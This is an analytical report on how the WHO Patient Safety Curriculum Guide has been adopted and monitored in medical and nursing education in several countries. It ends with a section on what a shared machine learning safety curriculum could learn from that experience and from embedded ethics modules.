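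Riphah International University is a good example of the planning stage. In March and April 2017, Samreen Misbah, a master's student in health professions education, interviewed nine of its senior teachers and the head of its new institute for healthcare safety. She asked what would help or hinder the WHO's curriculum in Pakistan's medical degrees. Misbah and Mahboob (2017) report the answers in *Strengths, weaknesses, opportunities, and threats analysis*.

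The teachers found the Guide flexible and thought it would be easy to use once the university had adapted it. They wanted a formal curriculum that began early in the degree, because students were learning the subject piecemeal and did not see why it mattered. They expected most difficulties to involve people. Teachers did not know the subject and needed training first, and the interviewees expected resistance at several levels because hospitals had no culture of patient safety.

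They preferred to start with separate modules at one university and let other universities follow after seeing the results. They thought that introducing the whole Guide at once would cause problems and strain resources. Ginsburg and colleagues, however, treat separate modules as something that schools need to leave behind. The two views are compatible if modules are a first step towards embedding, but there is a risk that a school will add a module and consider the job done.

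Misbah concludes that the curriculum can succeed if the Pakistan Medical and Dental Council, which regulates medical degrees, makes it compulsory. This supports the third proposal, but the evidence is limited because Misbah interviewed only ten people, all at one university and none from the council. The nine teachers among them all had a background in medical education, so they were probably more open to a new subject than their colleagues.

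### Short courses in Pakistan, Egypt and Jordan

Three universities went further and taught students. All three are in the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, which includes Pakistan and Egypt.

| | Karachi, Pakistan | Ismailia, Egypt | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Aga Khan University | Suez Canal University | A public university |
| Students | 98 third-year medical students, then four more groups, mostly in nursing | 71 sixth-year medical students | 373 nursing students |
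| Content | A course from Johns Hopkins University, adapted | Three WHO topics | Two WHO topics |
| Length | Five half-days | Three days | Sessions within several courses during one term |
| Main measure | A test and self-ratings | A multiple-choice test | Self-ratings |

The Karachi course is the best documented, and it did not use the Guide. Ahmed, Asif and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Incorporating patient safety and quality into the medical school curriculum*. Earlier attempts at the university had failed because nobody could find a way to teach the whole class at once. The university then found room for the course in a two-month block that prepares students for their first hospital placements and sets aside a week for unusual subjects. In March 2021 the whole class heard an online lecture each day and then split into groups of ten to discuss cases and act out scenes. The teachers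 were doctors, nurses, safety experts and infection control staff, some of them from abroad.

The average score on a 20-question test rose from 13.2 to 16.1, but systems thinking scores rose only from 3.85 to 4.00 out of 5. Students also rated their own knowledge higher in all nine areas, but they gave their "before" ratings from memory after the course. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this timing stops students from overrating their earlier knowledge. However, it also lets students see both ratings side by side, so a grateful student can easily make the second one higher.

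The university repeated the course until April 2022, for one more class of medical students and three of nursing students. Ayub, Afzal and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring medical and nursing students' perceptions about a patient safety course*, analysed what 577 of the 641 students wrote about it afterwards. Among medical students, 28.3% mentioned systems thinking or avoiding blame, compared with 8.1% of nursing students. Nursing students wrote more often about being careful and vigilant (21.6%, against 9.2%). Students chose what to write about, so those who didn't mention systems did not necessarily reject the idea. Still, many of the nursing students seem to have finished the course determined to try harder, which is close to the person approach that patient safety courses are meant to correct.

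The university in Karachi probably chose a course from Baltimore over the WHO's free one because of personal links. Hanan Aboumatar, who had led the evaluation of the original course at Johns Hopkins, co-wrote both papers about the Karachi version. The university also has its own patient safety centre and a large teaching hospital, so its success is a poor guide to what an ordinary Pakistani medical school could do. Elsewhere in the country, little had changed since the interviews in Islamabad. In 2022 Ahmed and colleagues wrote that Pakistan had no dedicated patient safety curriculum and that what schools taught varied widely.

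*Implementation and evaluation of a patient safety course in a problem-based learning program* (Eltony, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2017) describes an Egyptian course that used the Guide to teach the introductory topic, infection control and medication safety. The students were near the end of their degree, so the course could start from incidents they had seen on the wards. They also filled in incident report cards, and 46.7% thought that most incidents happened in the emergency room.

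Test scores rose by 50% on the introductory topic, 39% on infection control and 45% on medication safety. These are relative gains, not percentage points. As in Karachi, the test came right after a few days of concentrated teaching, when scores are likely to be highest.

In Jordan, the teaching was more limited and the evaluation has a serious error. Al-Nawafleh, Musleh and Nawafleh (2024) report in *The patient safety curriculum* that their university taught only two of the eleven topics, the introduction and infection control, because it lacked money and resources for more. Its own lecturers gave the classes and replaced the WHO's cases with recent Jordanian ones. Students answered the WHO's 23 opinion questions before the teaching, in September 2019, and again after it, in December, returning 253 questionnaires the first time and 218 the second.

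The paper concludes that the course significantly improved knowledge and attitudes. But the p-values in its tables test whether students who gave a high answer in September also gave one in December, so they don't show how easily chance could explain each change. With 218 students, a correlation of 0.034 produces a p-value of about 0.62, which is the value printed beside it.

The tables contain enough information to redo the test, assuming 218 matched pairs of answers. The results then look different:

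- All seven ratings of students' own knowledge rose by more than chance would easily explain. The paper counts only five. The largest rise, from 1.90 to 2.87 out of 5, was on the role of health organisations in reporting errors.
- Students' willingness to talk about their own errors did not clearly change, although the paper says that it improved.
- Two of the four attitudes became clearly less positive. Agreement that it is important to learn how to deal with one's errors before leaving nursing school fell from 4.49 to 4.23, a change that the paper presents as a success.

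As in the WHO's trials, students felt better informed, but their attitudes, which were already very positive, did not improve. The study had no control group, and Al-Nawafleh and colleagues acknowledge that students may have learned about safety elsewhere during the term.

### Whether the teaching lasted

There is no evidence that any of the three courses became a permanent part of a degree. The Karachi course ran for at least two years. The Jordanian university was rewriting its nursing degree and intended to include patient safety, but Al-Nawafleh and colleagues write that no nursing degree in Jordan yet had formal training in the subject. A Jordanian university had taken part in the WHO's second trial years earlier, so a successful trial at one school was evidently not enough to change nursing education across the country.

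Published evidence from poorer countries is generally scarce. *Patient safety education in undergraduate medical education through a global lens* (Aldardeir, Abdullah and Jones, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of teaching for medical students from 2013 to 2023. Only two, on the courses in Karachi and Ismailia, came from countries that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. None came from the WHO's African region, and none followed patient safety teaching through a whole medical degree. The review covered only medical students and papers available in English, so it excluded nursing courses such as the Jordanian one and probably missed work in Spanish, Portuguese and French.

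Aldardeir and colleagues also cite an analysis of medical curricula in Brazil, which found that schools taught patient safety in fragments and covered none of the WHO's topics in full. Infection control and medication safety have long been part of medicine, so a school can cover part of a topic without deciding to teach patient safety, and may appear to have adopted some of the Guide when it has not.

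### Nursing degrees in Kenya

In 2017, Mbuthia and Moleki searched the nursing curriculum documents of two Kenyan universities for ideas from the WHO's Guide and from an American framework for nurses (*Perspectives on Patient Safety Education in the Kenyan Preregistration Nursing Curriculum*, 2018). They found no course, theme, competence or exam that dealt explicitly with patient safety. The documents covered infection control, medication safety and invasive procedures to some extent, but not the social and cultural skills in the two frameworks.

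Kenya's nursing regulator had accredited both degrees, so accreditation evidently did not require an explicit patient safety course. This lends some support to using accreditation to introduce the subject, though whether Kenyan schools could meet such a requirement is untested.

Mbuthia and Moleki also interviewed 13 university staff and 14 nurses at the hospitals where students train. Most had never had training in patient safety. Some lecturers covered it anyway, particularly those who had dealt with safety problems in their own work, so what students learned depended on who taught them.

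Conditions in the hospitals were a further obstacle. Staff described a culture of blame in which nurses did not fill in incident reports and students kept quiet because they feared the consequences. One nurse said that a ward built for 40 patients held 60, with three or four sharing a bed, and that "sometimes there is even no water in the taps for washing hands". Another said that she might be alone on a shift with more than four students to supervise.

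A lecturer can teach the WHO's topic on infection control in a hospital without running water, but students cannot practise what they learn there. They may find the systems approach easier to grasp, since the lack of water is clearly not a nurse's fault. The four stages that Ginsburg and colleagues use could be misleading for these hospitals, because embedding depends on nurses and doctors showing students safe habits at the bedside, which would require water, beds and staff as well as a curriculum.

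Universities in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe taught from the Guide in the WHO's trials, which shows that African schools can use it. Those universities volunteered, whereas Mbuthia and Moleki chose two Kenyan universities for convenience. Two universities are too few to represent Kenya or Africa, but they may be more typical than the ones that volunteered.

Some countries have begun to train staff who already work in hospitals, which could help with both untrained teachers and poor examples on the wards. In North Macedonia, a middle-income country in the European region that the 2016 surveys left out, Zisovska, Fonseca and colleagues (2025) ran a four-day workshop for health workers, described in *Developing and evaluating a proof-of-concept patient safety training programme*. They first studied the gaps in the country's hospitals, where blame was also common, and designed the workshop to address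 those gaps. They measured what participants had learned by the end, but it would take years to find out whether participants go on to teach students differently.

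## Global targets and checks of what schools teach, 2019–2026

In May 2019 the World Health Assembly passed a resolution urging governments to make patient safety a priority in health policy. According to the WHO's page on the *Global Patient Safety Action Plan*, the Assembly also asked for a global plan, and in 2021 it adopted one that runs to 2030. The plan covers education, so health ministries now report to the WHO on what universities teach about patient safety, although universities make many of the decisions about that teaching.

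### The education indicator

The fifth of the seven objectives in the WHO's *Global Patient Safety Action Plan 2021–2030* (2021) concerns the education, skills and safety of health workers. Under it, the WHO recommends that countries adopt the Guide nationally and build patient safety into undergraduate, postgraduate and continuing education, preferably with several professions learning together. It also recommends that countries make competence in patient safety a requirement for health workers' licences. After the 2016 surveys, Ginsburg and colleagues had similarly suggested making the subject a condition of accreditation.

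The WHO tracks the plan with ten core indicators. The sixth is the share of countries where the training of health professionals includes a patient safety curriculum.

The indicator counts any patient safety curriculum, whether or not it comes from the Guide, and sets no minimum number of topics or hours. It is unclear whether a curriculum for one profession is enough. A country could meet the indicator if its ministry issues a curriculum that few universities follow. It could also miss the indicator because it has no national curriculum, even if its universities teach the subject well.

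### What 108 governments reported

WHO opened its first survey on the plan in October 2022. It invited all 194 member states and three associate members, and each health ministry named an officer to answer. The officer marked 175 criteria, five for each strategy, as fully met, partially met or not met, and gave reasons, with evidence where possible. By May 2023, 141 states had started the survey and 108 had submitted it. WHO's *Interim Report* (2023) gave preliminary results that month. The full results came a year later in WHO's *Global patient safety report 2024* (2024).

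| Criterion | Countries that fully met it | Countries part of the way |
|---|---|---|
| The country has adopted or adapted the Guide | 17% | 45% |
| Undergraduate degrees in all health professions include patient safety | 20% | 53% (at least one profession) |
| All relevant postgraduate courses include it | 23% | 43% (at least one course) |
| The country has enough people who can train others | 10% | |
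| Health workers need competence in patient safety for a licence | 13% | 21% |

Some of these figures differ slightly elsewhere in the same publication. The summary gives 14% for both trainers and licences. The text gives a quarter as the share of countries that had not begun to adopt the Guide, but the chart beside it shows 29%. The chart is probably right, because its four shares add up to 100%.

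About 22 of the 108 countries (20%) met the education indicator. The share was 25% in both Europe and the Americas, 14% in Africa (three of the 21 countries that answered), and zero in the Eastern Mediterranean, where ten countries answered.

The WHO seems to have calculated the indicator in two ways. The global figure of 20% matches the share of countries with patient safety in all undergraduate degrees, but the figures for Africa and Europe match the shares for postgraduate medical courses. The undergraduate shares are lower, at 10% in Africa and 19% in Europe. The effect is small, but it makes comparisons between a region and the world average unreliable.

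The 20% figure could also understate coverage, because a country apparently had to cover every health profession to count. Another 53% covered at least one profession. Coverage was highest in nursing, with 67% of countries reporting patient safety in nursing degrees.

About 18 countries had adopted or adapted the Guide, and most of the early adopters were high-income or upper-middle-income. In Africa, only one of the 21 had done so. The WHO's examples of the Guide "in action" show how much the word "adopted" can cover:

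- Singapore based its national outcomes for medical graduates on the Guide.
- Malaysia has run a course in line with it for junior health professionals since 2017.
- Mongolia translated it and began a six-month training course in 2022.
- Switzerland put parts of it into the core competencies for medical degrees, but each university still sets its own curriculum.
- Iran translated it but had yet to put it into the curricula of the various disciplines.

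Costa Rica is on the list because of a law that requires larger health establishments to train staff in worker safety rather than patient safety.

The WHO also reports that 65% of the countries with patient safety in all their undergraduate and postgraduate curricula had adopted the Guide, and infers that the Guide makes such teaching easier to introduce. It may do so, but the 65% represents at most about 14 countries, since only about 22 had included patient safety in all undergraduate degrees. A ministry that cares about patient safety is also likely both to adopt the Guide and to add the subject to curricula, whether or not the Guide makes that easier.

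WHO acknowledges that officers may have given favourable answers because they responded on behalf of their governments and not anonymously, and that some of the information they needed lay outside the health ministry. It saw no significant over-reporting in most countries, but the evidence officers supplied varied in depth. "Work in progress" is also an easy answer for an unsure officer to defend, so there is more reason to doubt the 45% who said they were working on adopting the Guide than the 17% who said they had finished.

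Of the 61 high-income countries, 43 (70%) took part, compared with 65 of the other 133 (49%), although the WHO describes the difference as marginal. If none of the countries that did not take part had a patient safety curriculum, the worldwide share of countries with one would be about 11% instead of 20%.

The WHO planned to repeat the survey every two years, and the Assembly has asked for progress reports until 2031. In June 2026, however, the patient safety page of the Global Health Observatory, the WHO's public database, still showed the 2022–23 results. The 20% is therefore the latest figure, and there is no second survey to show whether it is rising.

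### What Spanish syllabuses contain

A syllabus is more direct evidence of what a school teaches than a ministry's answer. For *Evaluating the Integration of Patient Safety in Medical Training in Spain*, Aranaz Andrés, Espinel Ruiz and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of all 49 Spanish medical faculties between April and August 2023. They were looking for the 2023–24 syllabuses, which set out the aims, content and assessment of each course. They found them for 38 faculties and recorded which of the Guide's eleven topics each faculty covered.

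| Topic | Faculties (of 38) |
|---|---|
| 1. What is patient safety? | 31 |
| 2. Human factors | 0 |
| 3. Systems and complexity | 2 |
| 4. Being an effective team player | 2 |
| 5. Learning from errors | 7 |
| 6. Managing clinical risk | 6 |
| 7. Quality improvement | 13 |
| 8. Engaging with patients and carers | 3 |
| 9. Infection control | 24 |
| 10. Invasive procedures | 4 |
| 11. Medication safety | 2 |

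Seven of the 38 faculties (18%) covered no topics, and 21 (55%) covered one to three. The paper gives the second figure as 56%, apparently from adding rounded percentages. The median was two topics and the maximum was seven.

These results depend heavily on the rule that a topic counted only if the syllabus for that subject explicitly mentioned patient safety. A pharmacology course could spend a month on prescribing errors and get no credit if its syllabus never used that term. This probably explains why only two faculties got credit for medication safety, which was one of the most popular topics in the WHO's second trial. The researchers also concentrated on clinical, surgical, preventive medicine and management subjects, so they may have missed teaching on teamwork or communication with patients in psychology or ethics courses.

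The rule can overstate teaching too. The same number of faculties covered the introductory topic, "What is patient safety?", as covered any topic at all, so a syllabus that mentioned patient safety probably got credit for that topic almost automatically. Four faculties covered only one topic, which may mean a few minutes in a lecture. Infection control may have scored well partly because 22 faculties taught patient safety mainly in preventive medicine, which already covers infections. Nobody checked whether lecturers taught what the syllabuses listed, and a syllabus doesn't show what students learned.

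The absence of human factors is harder to dismiss, because no older course would obviously cover the subject. A general lack of experts is also unlikely to be the whole reason, since Spain is a rich country with many universities that teach engineering and psychology.

Eleven faculties are missing from the results. If none of them taught any of the topics, the share of faculties teaching at least one would fall from 82% to 63%, and if they all taught at least one, it would rise to 86%. Private faculties were less likely to have their syllabuses online (8 of 13, compared with 30 of 36 public ones).

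Aranaz Andrés and colleagues report that 26 of 30 public faculties covered patient safety, compared with 5 of 8 private ones, a gap that could easily be chance. They call the difference significant and give a p-value of 0.000, but redoing their Fisher's exact test on the numbers in their table gives about 0.15. There is therefore no need for their suggested explanation, that private faculties prefer newer technologies that excite students.

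Spain has had a national patient safety strategy since 2005, and in 2008 the government included strategies for patient safety in the competencies that medical students must acquire. Fifteen years later, seven of the 38 faculties did not mention the subject in the syllabuses researchers checked, so national requirements were evidently not enough to get it into every course. Spain also took part in the WHO's survey. Its ministry could have truthfully answered that medical degrees cover patient safety, even though the typical faculty listed two topics out of eleven.

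The method used to check what schools teach may affect the results as much as the country studied. Aranaz Andrés and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which 98% of Japanese medical schools reported teaching patient safety, with over 70% covering areas such as human factors. Japan's education ministry had added the subject to the medical curriculum in 2008, so some of the difference from Spain is probably real. But the Japanese schools were describing their own teaching, and a school could report that it teaches human factors without having the term in any syllabus.

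### Which countries publish studies

Published studies have a different bias, because a school appears in them only if someone there writes a paper. Aldardeir and colleagues compared what they call WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) with the rest. Of their 28 studies, 22 came from Europe, North America and Australia, including ten from the United States. The other six were two from Saudi Arabia and one each from Egypt, Pakistan, South Korea and Singapore.

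They count one study from the WHO's South-East Asia region, but none of the countries they list is in it. They probably meant Singapore, which is in the Western Pacific region. There were therefore no studies from South-East Asia or Africa.

The review included only six studies from outside the West, too few to show whether teaching works differently there. Teachers in those countries also have little material to draw on. Countries such as Britain and Germany have national standards for teaching patient safety, and several Western studies used errors from their own hospitals as cases. Few papers from any country discussed local culture, and Aldardeir and colleagues found almost nothing on how to teach openness about errors where staff still expect blame.

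Eleven studies used online courses from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit organisation, and seven used one of the Guide's two editions. The teaching ranged from a single 30-minute activity to courses spread over 17 months. Many researchers tested students' knowledge and some looked at behaviour, but none measured whether the teaching changed anything in an organisation, such as how a hospital handled errors.

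The imbalance is greater for training after the first degree. *What Do We Know About Contemporary Quality Improvement and Patient Safety Training* (2025), a review from Aristotle University of Thessaloniki and the WHO's office in Athens, covers 74 courses described in papers published from January 2020 to April 2024. Of these, 58 came from the United States, six from Europe, two from Asia and none from Africa. Most were for doctors, nearly always those still in specialist training, and only 20 included more than one profession.

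These courses taught almost the reverse of what schools chose in the WHO's trials. Half covered the basic tools of quality improvement, probably because American regulators require doctors in specialist training to take part in improving quality. No school in the second trial had taught these tools. Only six of the 74 courses included human factors engineering, so many doctors who do not learn it at medical school probably will not learn it later.

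Both reviews included only papers in English, and they are a better guide to who publishes about their teaching than to who teaches the subject. Courses such as those in Malaysia and Mongolia can run for years without appearing in a review.

### The WHO's mission to Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia was one of the ten Eastern Mediterranean countries in the WHO's survey, none of which met the education indicator. A year after the survey closed, the WHO sent a mission to Riyadh to help Saudi universities use the Guide in undergraduate degrees. It held meetings with the Saudi Patient Safety Centre and the Saudi Commission for Health Specialties from 13 to 16 May (WHO, 2024).

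The first day had talks and a discussion with health educators. On the second day, the team ran six focus groups for different specialties and spoke to students online. On the third day, groups from each discipline compared their curricula with the Guide. On the last day, four groups worked on a national plan. A WHO moderator then sorted the notes and recordings into themes.

The results are participants' opinions of their own courses, since nobody counted topics in syllabuses. The WHO lists only 60 participants in six groups, 20 of them students, and the published text still has an X where the numbers for pharmacy and allied health should be. The text states that all the health colleges in Saudi universities were represented, which probably means every type of college, as only ten participants came from medicine.

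Participants mostly agreed that the teaching existed but was scattered. One described it as "bits and pieces", and students reported learning about patient safety only after graduating. Several specialties thought they covered errors, infection control, invasive procedures and medication safety well. Quality improvement was weak in every discipline. Students had heard of the human factor in medicine but had not connected it with patient safety.

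Nursing programmes were again ahead and taught human factors to all students early in the degree. But nursing teachers pointed out that nobody measured whether the teaching worked and that no national assessment of competence in patient safety existed. Other complaints, especially about poor leadership and a reluctance to report errors, concerned hospitals more than universities.

Participants disagreed about when to teach the subject. Many wanted a separate module in the first year, while others thought students would not understand it before they had seen a ward, and the Guide allows either approach.

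The WHO's advice for the curriculum has six steps:

1. Map where existing courses already cover patient safety.
2. Label that content with the Guide's topics.
3. Find the gaps and write explicit learning outcomes for them.
4. Look for existing classes that could take the new material.
5. Add a compulsory course that students of different professions take together.
6. Test patient safety in written exams, practical exams and portfolios.

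Every step except the fifth closely follows Part A of the 2009 edition. The labelling would also make a check like the Spanish one more accurate, because a class on prescribing errors would then include the words "patient safety". The fifth step goes further than the Guide, which lets each school decide how to organise its teaching, and the WHO's own trials tested this step least.

The mission was meant to support the Guide's use, but it produced an analysis and recommendations rather than a national roll-out. WHO proposed a task force of educators, researchers, policymakers and patients to choose priorities and set a timetable. The mission set no deadlines or budget and did not specify which universities would start. WHO acknowledged that patients and policymakers had not contributed to the recommendations and that their views were still needed.

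It is not clear whether anyone set up the task force. In its newsletter for July to December 2025, the WHO's quality of care and patient safety team reported on work in the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Afghanistan, but mentioned Saudi Arabia only for contributing to a webinar on designing laws. A university in Riyadh had taken part in the first trial, but, as in Jordan, no organised nationwide teaching followed.

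### Where the Guide stands in 2026

As of 2026, the WHO has not revised or replaced the 2011 edition, which the mission took to Riyadh. The Action Plan's criterion on national adoption refers to that edition.

*Integration of patient safety into educational curricula and continuing professional training* (Eloranta, Ketola and Ikonen, 2026) compared the Guide with four other frameworks: the Australian one (2005), a Canadian one (2020), the syllabus of Britain's National Health Service (2022) and a Nordic one (2024). All five include systems thinking, teamwork, human factors, managing risk and learning from errors. The Guide's basic ideas have therefore lasted well, but some overlap is to be expected, because the Guide was based on the Australian framework and the others come from the same field.

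Eloranta and colleagues conclude that the Guide is conceptually sound but needs updating for present-day health care. The Nordic framework has whole areas on digital technology, organisational culture and preparing for emergencies. It also covers violence against staff and the distress health workers may feel after harming a patient. Technology is the clearest gap, since the 2011 edition has no separate topic on information technology, while nearly 90% of countries in the WHO's survey reported using electronic health records.

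The three researchers all work in Finland, one of the countries the Nordic framework serves, and they used their own judgement to list each framework's strengths and weaknesses. Their praise for the Nordic framework may therefore be a little generous. The point about the Guide's age does not depend on their judgement, because a text from 2011 does not cover the problems of the 2020s.

In December 2025, the WHO reported that its headquarters was still developing a Patient Safety Essentials Course for the WHO Academy, the organisation's training arm (WHO, 2025). Judging by its name, this is a course for people to take rather than material for universities to teach from. If lecturers can take it, the course could ease the shortage of trained teachers, though lecturers would still have to supply cases from their own hospitals.

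The staff who developed the course presented their progress at the last 2025 meeting of the Quality of Care and Patient Safety Education and Training Network, a European group. The meeting had 49 participants. Greece presented a review of existing training, and members shared updates on their work. The network was still discussing its development and its plans for 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect. It could give teachers the kind of forum that a tutor in the first trial had asked for.

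The WHO reorganised in 2025 and put patient safety, quality of care and infection prevention into one team. This could make it easier to update the Guide's material on infection control, but the team has announced no plan to revise the Guide. A university that starts teaching from it now will have to write its own material on electronic records and other digital tools.

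## What a shared, modular curriculum in machine learning safety could take from the Guide

Machine learning (ML) safety is the study of how to keep learned AI systems reliable, monitored and in line with what people intend. It has no equivalent of the Guide, because no international body has given universities a common set of topics. But lecturers who want to teach it have more to start from than medical teachers had in 2008, since several organisations offer free courses and textbooks.

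### Courses and textbooks that universities can reuse

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, offers a course, *Introduction to ML Safety*, for people who already know some deep learning. Its schedule lists recorded lectures, slides, notes, written questions and coding assignments. An early unit on accidents covers the Swiss cheese model, so its students may meet the same picture as students who learn from the Guide. The licence on the course's online repository lets anyone copy and change the files, but a listing of the repository showed no updates for almost two years.

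*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook by CAIS's director, Hendrycks, is free to read online. Its Creative Commons licence prohibits commercial use and the sharing of altered versions. A lecturer can hand out a chapter but needs permission to publish a translation or a version with different cases. Hendrycks also offers a shorter, updated version as a free course on Coursera.

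The AI Safety Atlas is a nine-chapter textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* describes it as open source, without naming a licence, and offers guides for discussion leaders. The *AI Safety Atlas* (2025) entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists English as the textbook's only language.

BlueDot Impact runs free courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, and reports in *AGI Strategy* that it has trained 12,000 people. Its *Running versions of our courses* allows anyone to adapt its reading lists, exercises and discussion documents if they credit BlueDot and market the course under another name. BlueDot does not own many of the readings it links to, so a group that wants to copy or translate them may have to ask each owner.

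| Material | Maintained by | What a lecturer gets | Sharing a changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to ML Safety | CAIS | Slides, recordings, notes, assignments | Allowed for the files in the repository |
| Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society | Hendrycks at CAIS | Textbook | Only with permission |
| AI Safety Atlas | CeSIA | Textbook, discussion guides | Probably allowed, but the terms are unclear |
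| BlueDot courses | BlueDot Impact | Reading lists, exercises, session plans | Allowed with credit and another name, but not for linked readings |

Nobody seems to have counted the university courses that use any of this. CeSIA's list comes closest, with 33 entries, including repeats. Nearly all are student groups or short bootcamps, and CeSIA describes only two as university courses, both at the écoles normales supérieures in France. CeSIA's *Impact* estimates that the Atlas reaches about 150 students a year at universities and more than 550 through AI safety groups. These figures, which come from the publisher itself, suggest that the Atlas has spread mostly outside degrees.

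Universities also teach the subject with their own material. The University of Tübingen in Germany ran a master's course, *AI Safety* (2026), in the summer, and the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran one on AI alignment, *CS 690S* (2026), in the spring. Some lecturers already borrow from one another. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course shared by several universities, lists the CAIS textbook among its readings, along with lecture notes from Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. The syllabus and lecture recordings of Harvard's first AI safety course are public.

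*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) looked at a selection of courses from several countries. The university courses tended to explain how models work, then introduce safety concepts, then have students design tests or analyse failures. Courses in Japan, where the three researchers teach, were more often about ethics and general knowledge of AI. A common outline may be emerging, but the selection was small and the paper describes it as illustrative.

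### Ethics modules inside computing courses

All of these are separate courses. The best-known attempt to put modules into existing computing courses is Harvard's Embedded EthiCS, which began in 2017. A philosopher and the course's lecturer choose an ethical question that the technical material raises, and the philosopher teaches one or two classes on it and sets an assignment. The programme teaches ethics, which only partly overlaps with ML safety, but its method is close to the third of the Guide's four ways to place new material.

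*Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot in 14 courses over three semesters. One doctoral student wrote the first four modules, and two wrote ten more the following year. Students in a networks course discussed whether Facebook had a duty to suppress false news. Those in a machine learning course designed a fair hiring algorithm and defended their choices.

After the classes, students rated how much they agreed with five statements. Grosz and colleagues published the results of ten surveys from nine of the courses.

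| Statement | Lowest share agreeing | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The session was interesting | 80% | 100% |
| It was relevant to me | 78% | 100% |
| It helped me think more clearly about the issues | 60% | 100% |
| It increased my interest in learning about the issues | 72% | 100% |
| I would like more ethics in future computer science courses | 73% | 100% |

These are good ratings from students who had not signed up for a philosophy class. But the study had no pre-session survey or comparison group, and it counted "somewhat agree" as agreement. Some of the groups must also have been very small. All five figures for the introductory AI course, which had the lowest score in the table, are multiples of 20%, as they would be if five students had answered.

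Students who skipped the session probably did not answer either. In The Harvard Crimson's *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, a student reports that around 50 people came to an optional session, held two days after an exam, in a programming course with nearly 200 enrolled. Grosz and colleagues had advised lecturers to attend and to make the assignment count towards the grade, so that students would not treat the module as an extra. The WHO Guide gives much the same reason for putting patient safety in exams.

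The University of Toronto, which drew on Harvard's programme, has better evidence. Its researchers added two modules on contact tracing during the pandemic to a second programming course and questioned students in another course that had no such modules. Somerset's *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'* gives the results on a scale of interest and confidence with a maximum of 42.

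| | Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| With modules | 217 | 28.14 | 32.39 |
| Without modules | 624 | 27.87 | 28.21 |

Students with the modules gained about 3.9 points more than the others. The researchers did not assign students to the groups at random, and the groups differed in the share of women and of students whose parents had not gone to university. The students also rated themselves. Still, the comparison group makes it unlikely that the rise came from other things students were learning that term, a possibility that neither of the WHO's trials could rule out.

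The University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* summarises two later studies. One found that more modules were not necessarily better, and that a few spread over a degree might be enough to keep attitudes positive. The other, which asked students about work placements, suggests that the modules helped some of them deal with ethical problems there. The programme grew from 400 students in its first year to just under 5,000 enrolments in 2023–24, according to the University of Toronto's *About Us*. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), from Northeastern University in Boston, also reported good results from a similar programme, but noted that the approach's popularity had grown faster than the evidence for it.

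Computing departments can evidently make room for a module when their staff want one. In *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (Harvard Gazette, 2025), Matthew Kopec, who directs Harvard's programme, says its founders once had to work hard to persuade lecturers to fit modules into packed courses. Since ChatGPT's release, more lecturers have asked for modules than the programme can supply.

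### One required topic and a free choice of the rest

The first trial required schools to teach one topic, the introduction, and let them choose the rest. This seems to have worked fairly well, since more schools returned data on the introduction than on any other topic. It also gave the evaluators a common topic to compare across schools. A shared ML safety curriculum could easily copy this rule by requiring one session on how learned systems fail and why their designers may not notice.

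Letting schools choose their topics has worked less well. In the second trial, no school taught quality improvement, at least partly because of a lack of teachers, and few students were taught about human factors or systems. An ML department might similarly choose to teach robustness to altered images, which its staff publish on, and leave out how to investigate an accident with a deployed system.

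But schools do sometimes choose unfamiliar topics. Human factors was new to most medical teachers too, yet five of the ten schools in the first trial taught it, which tied it with learning from errors as the second most common topic. Some of those schools had found a local expert or tutors who already knew the material. In Spain, by contrast, a fair number of medical faculties listed quality improvement and none listed human factors. Schools' choices seem to depend more on who is available to teach a topic than on how unfamiliar it is.

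One solution would be to require the introduction and one topic from a short list of those that departments tend to avoid, and to provide a recorded lecture or a visiting speaker for each. There is good evidence that free choice leaves gaps, which appear in both trials, the 2016 survey and Spanish syllabuses. It is uncertain whether a stricter rule would fill them, since schools might teach the extra topic badly or decline to take part. Free choice also probably helped the WHO to recruit volunteers.

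### A teacher's guide, with training

Teachers liked Part A of the Guide, but a lack of trained teachers was still the most common barrier in the 2016 survey. ML safety is likely to have the same problem. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, how well they knew eight terms.

| Term | Experts who had at most heard of it |
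|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a basic statistical method | 2% |
| The AI alignment problem, how to make AI systems pursue what people intend | 33% |
| Scalable oversight, supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |

According to Field's summary, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which cannot be right if 37% knew at least a little about it. About one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and those interested in safety were probably more likely to reply, so lecturers in general may have known even less. But the survey is nearly two years old, and AI safety has often been in the news since.

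Harvard avoids the problem by bringing in philosophers. Grosz and colleagues report that one philosopher can handle modules in three or four courses a term, which is about as much work as teaching two ordinary discussion groups. This guarantees that someone in the room knows the subject, but the university has to pay for it, and demand can outgrow the staff. The alternative is to train the lecturers a department already has. Kopec says his team can train groups from other universities in a week, and the team has helped Stanford, Toronto and others start programmes. BlueDot publishes the session plans from its training for discussion leaders but will not run the training for other groups.

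A full course needs much more staff time. Harvard's first AI safety course had about 70 students, one professor and four teaching assistants, and it relied heavily on guest lecturers. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant recommends the course to other universities but adds that it needed staff willing to give it a lot of time. The published syllabus and marking schemes should save the next university some of that work, and a grantmaker replied to the post offering possible help with administrative costs.

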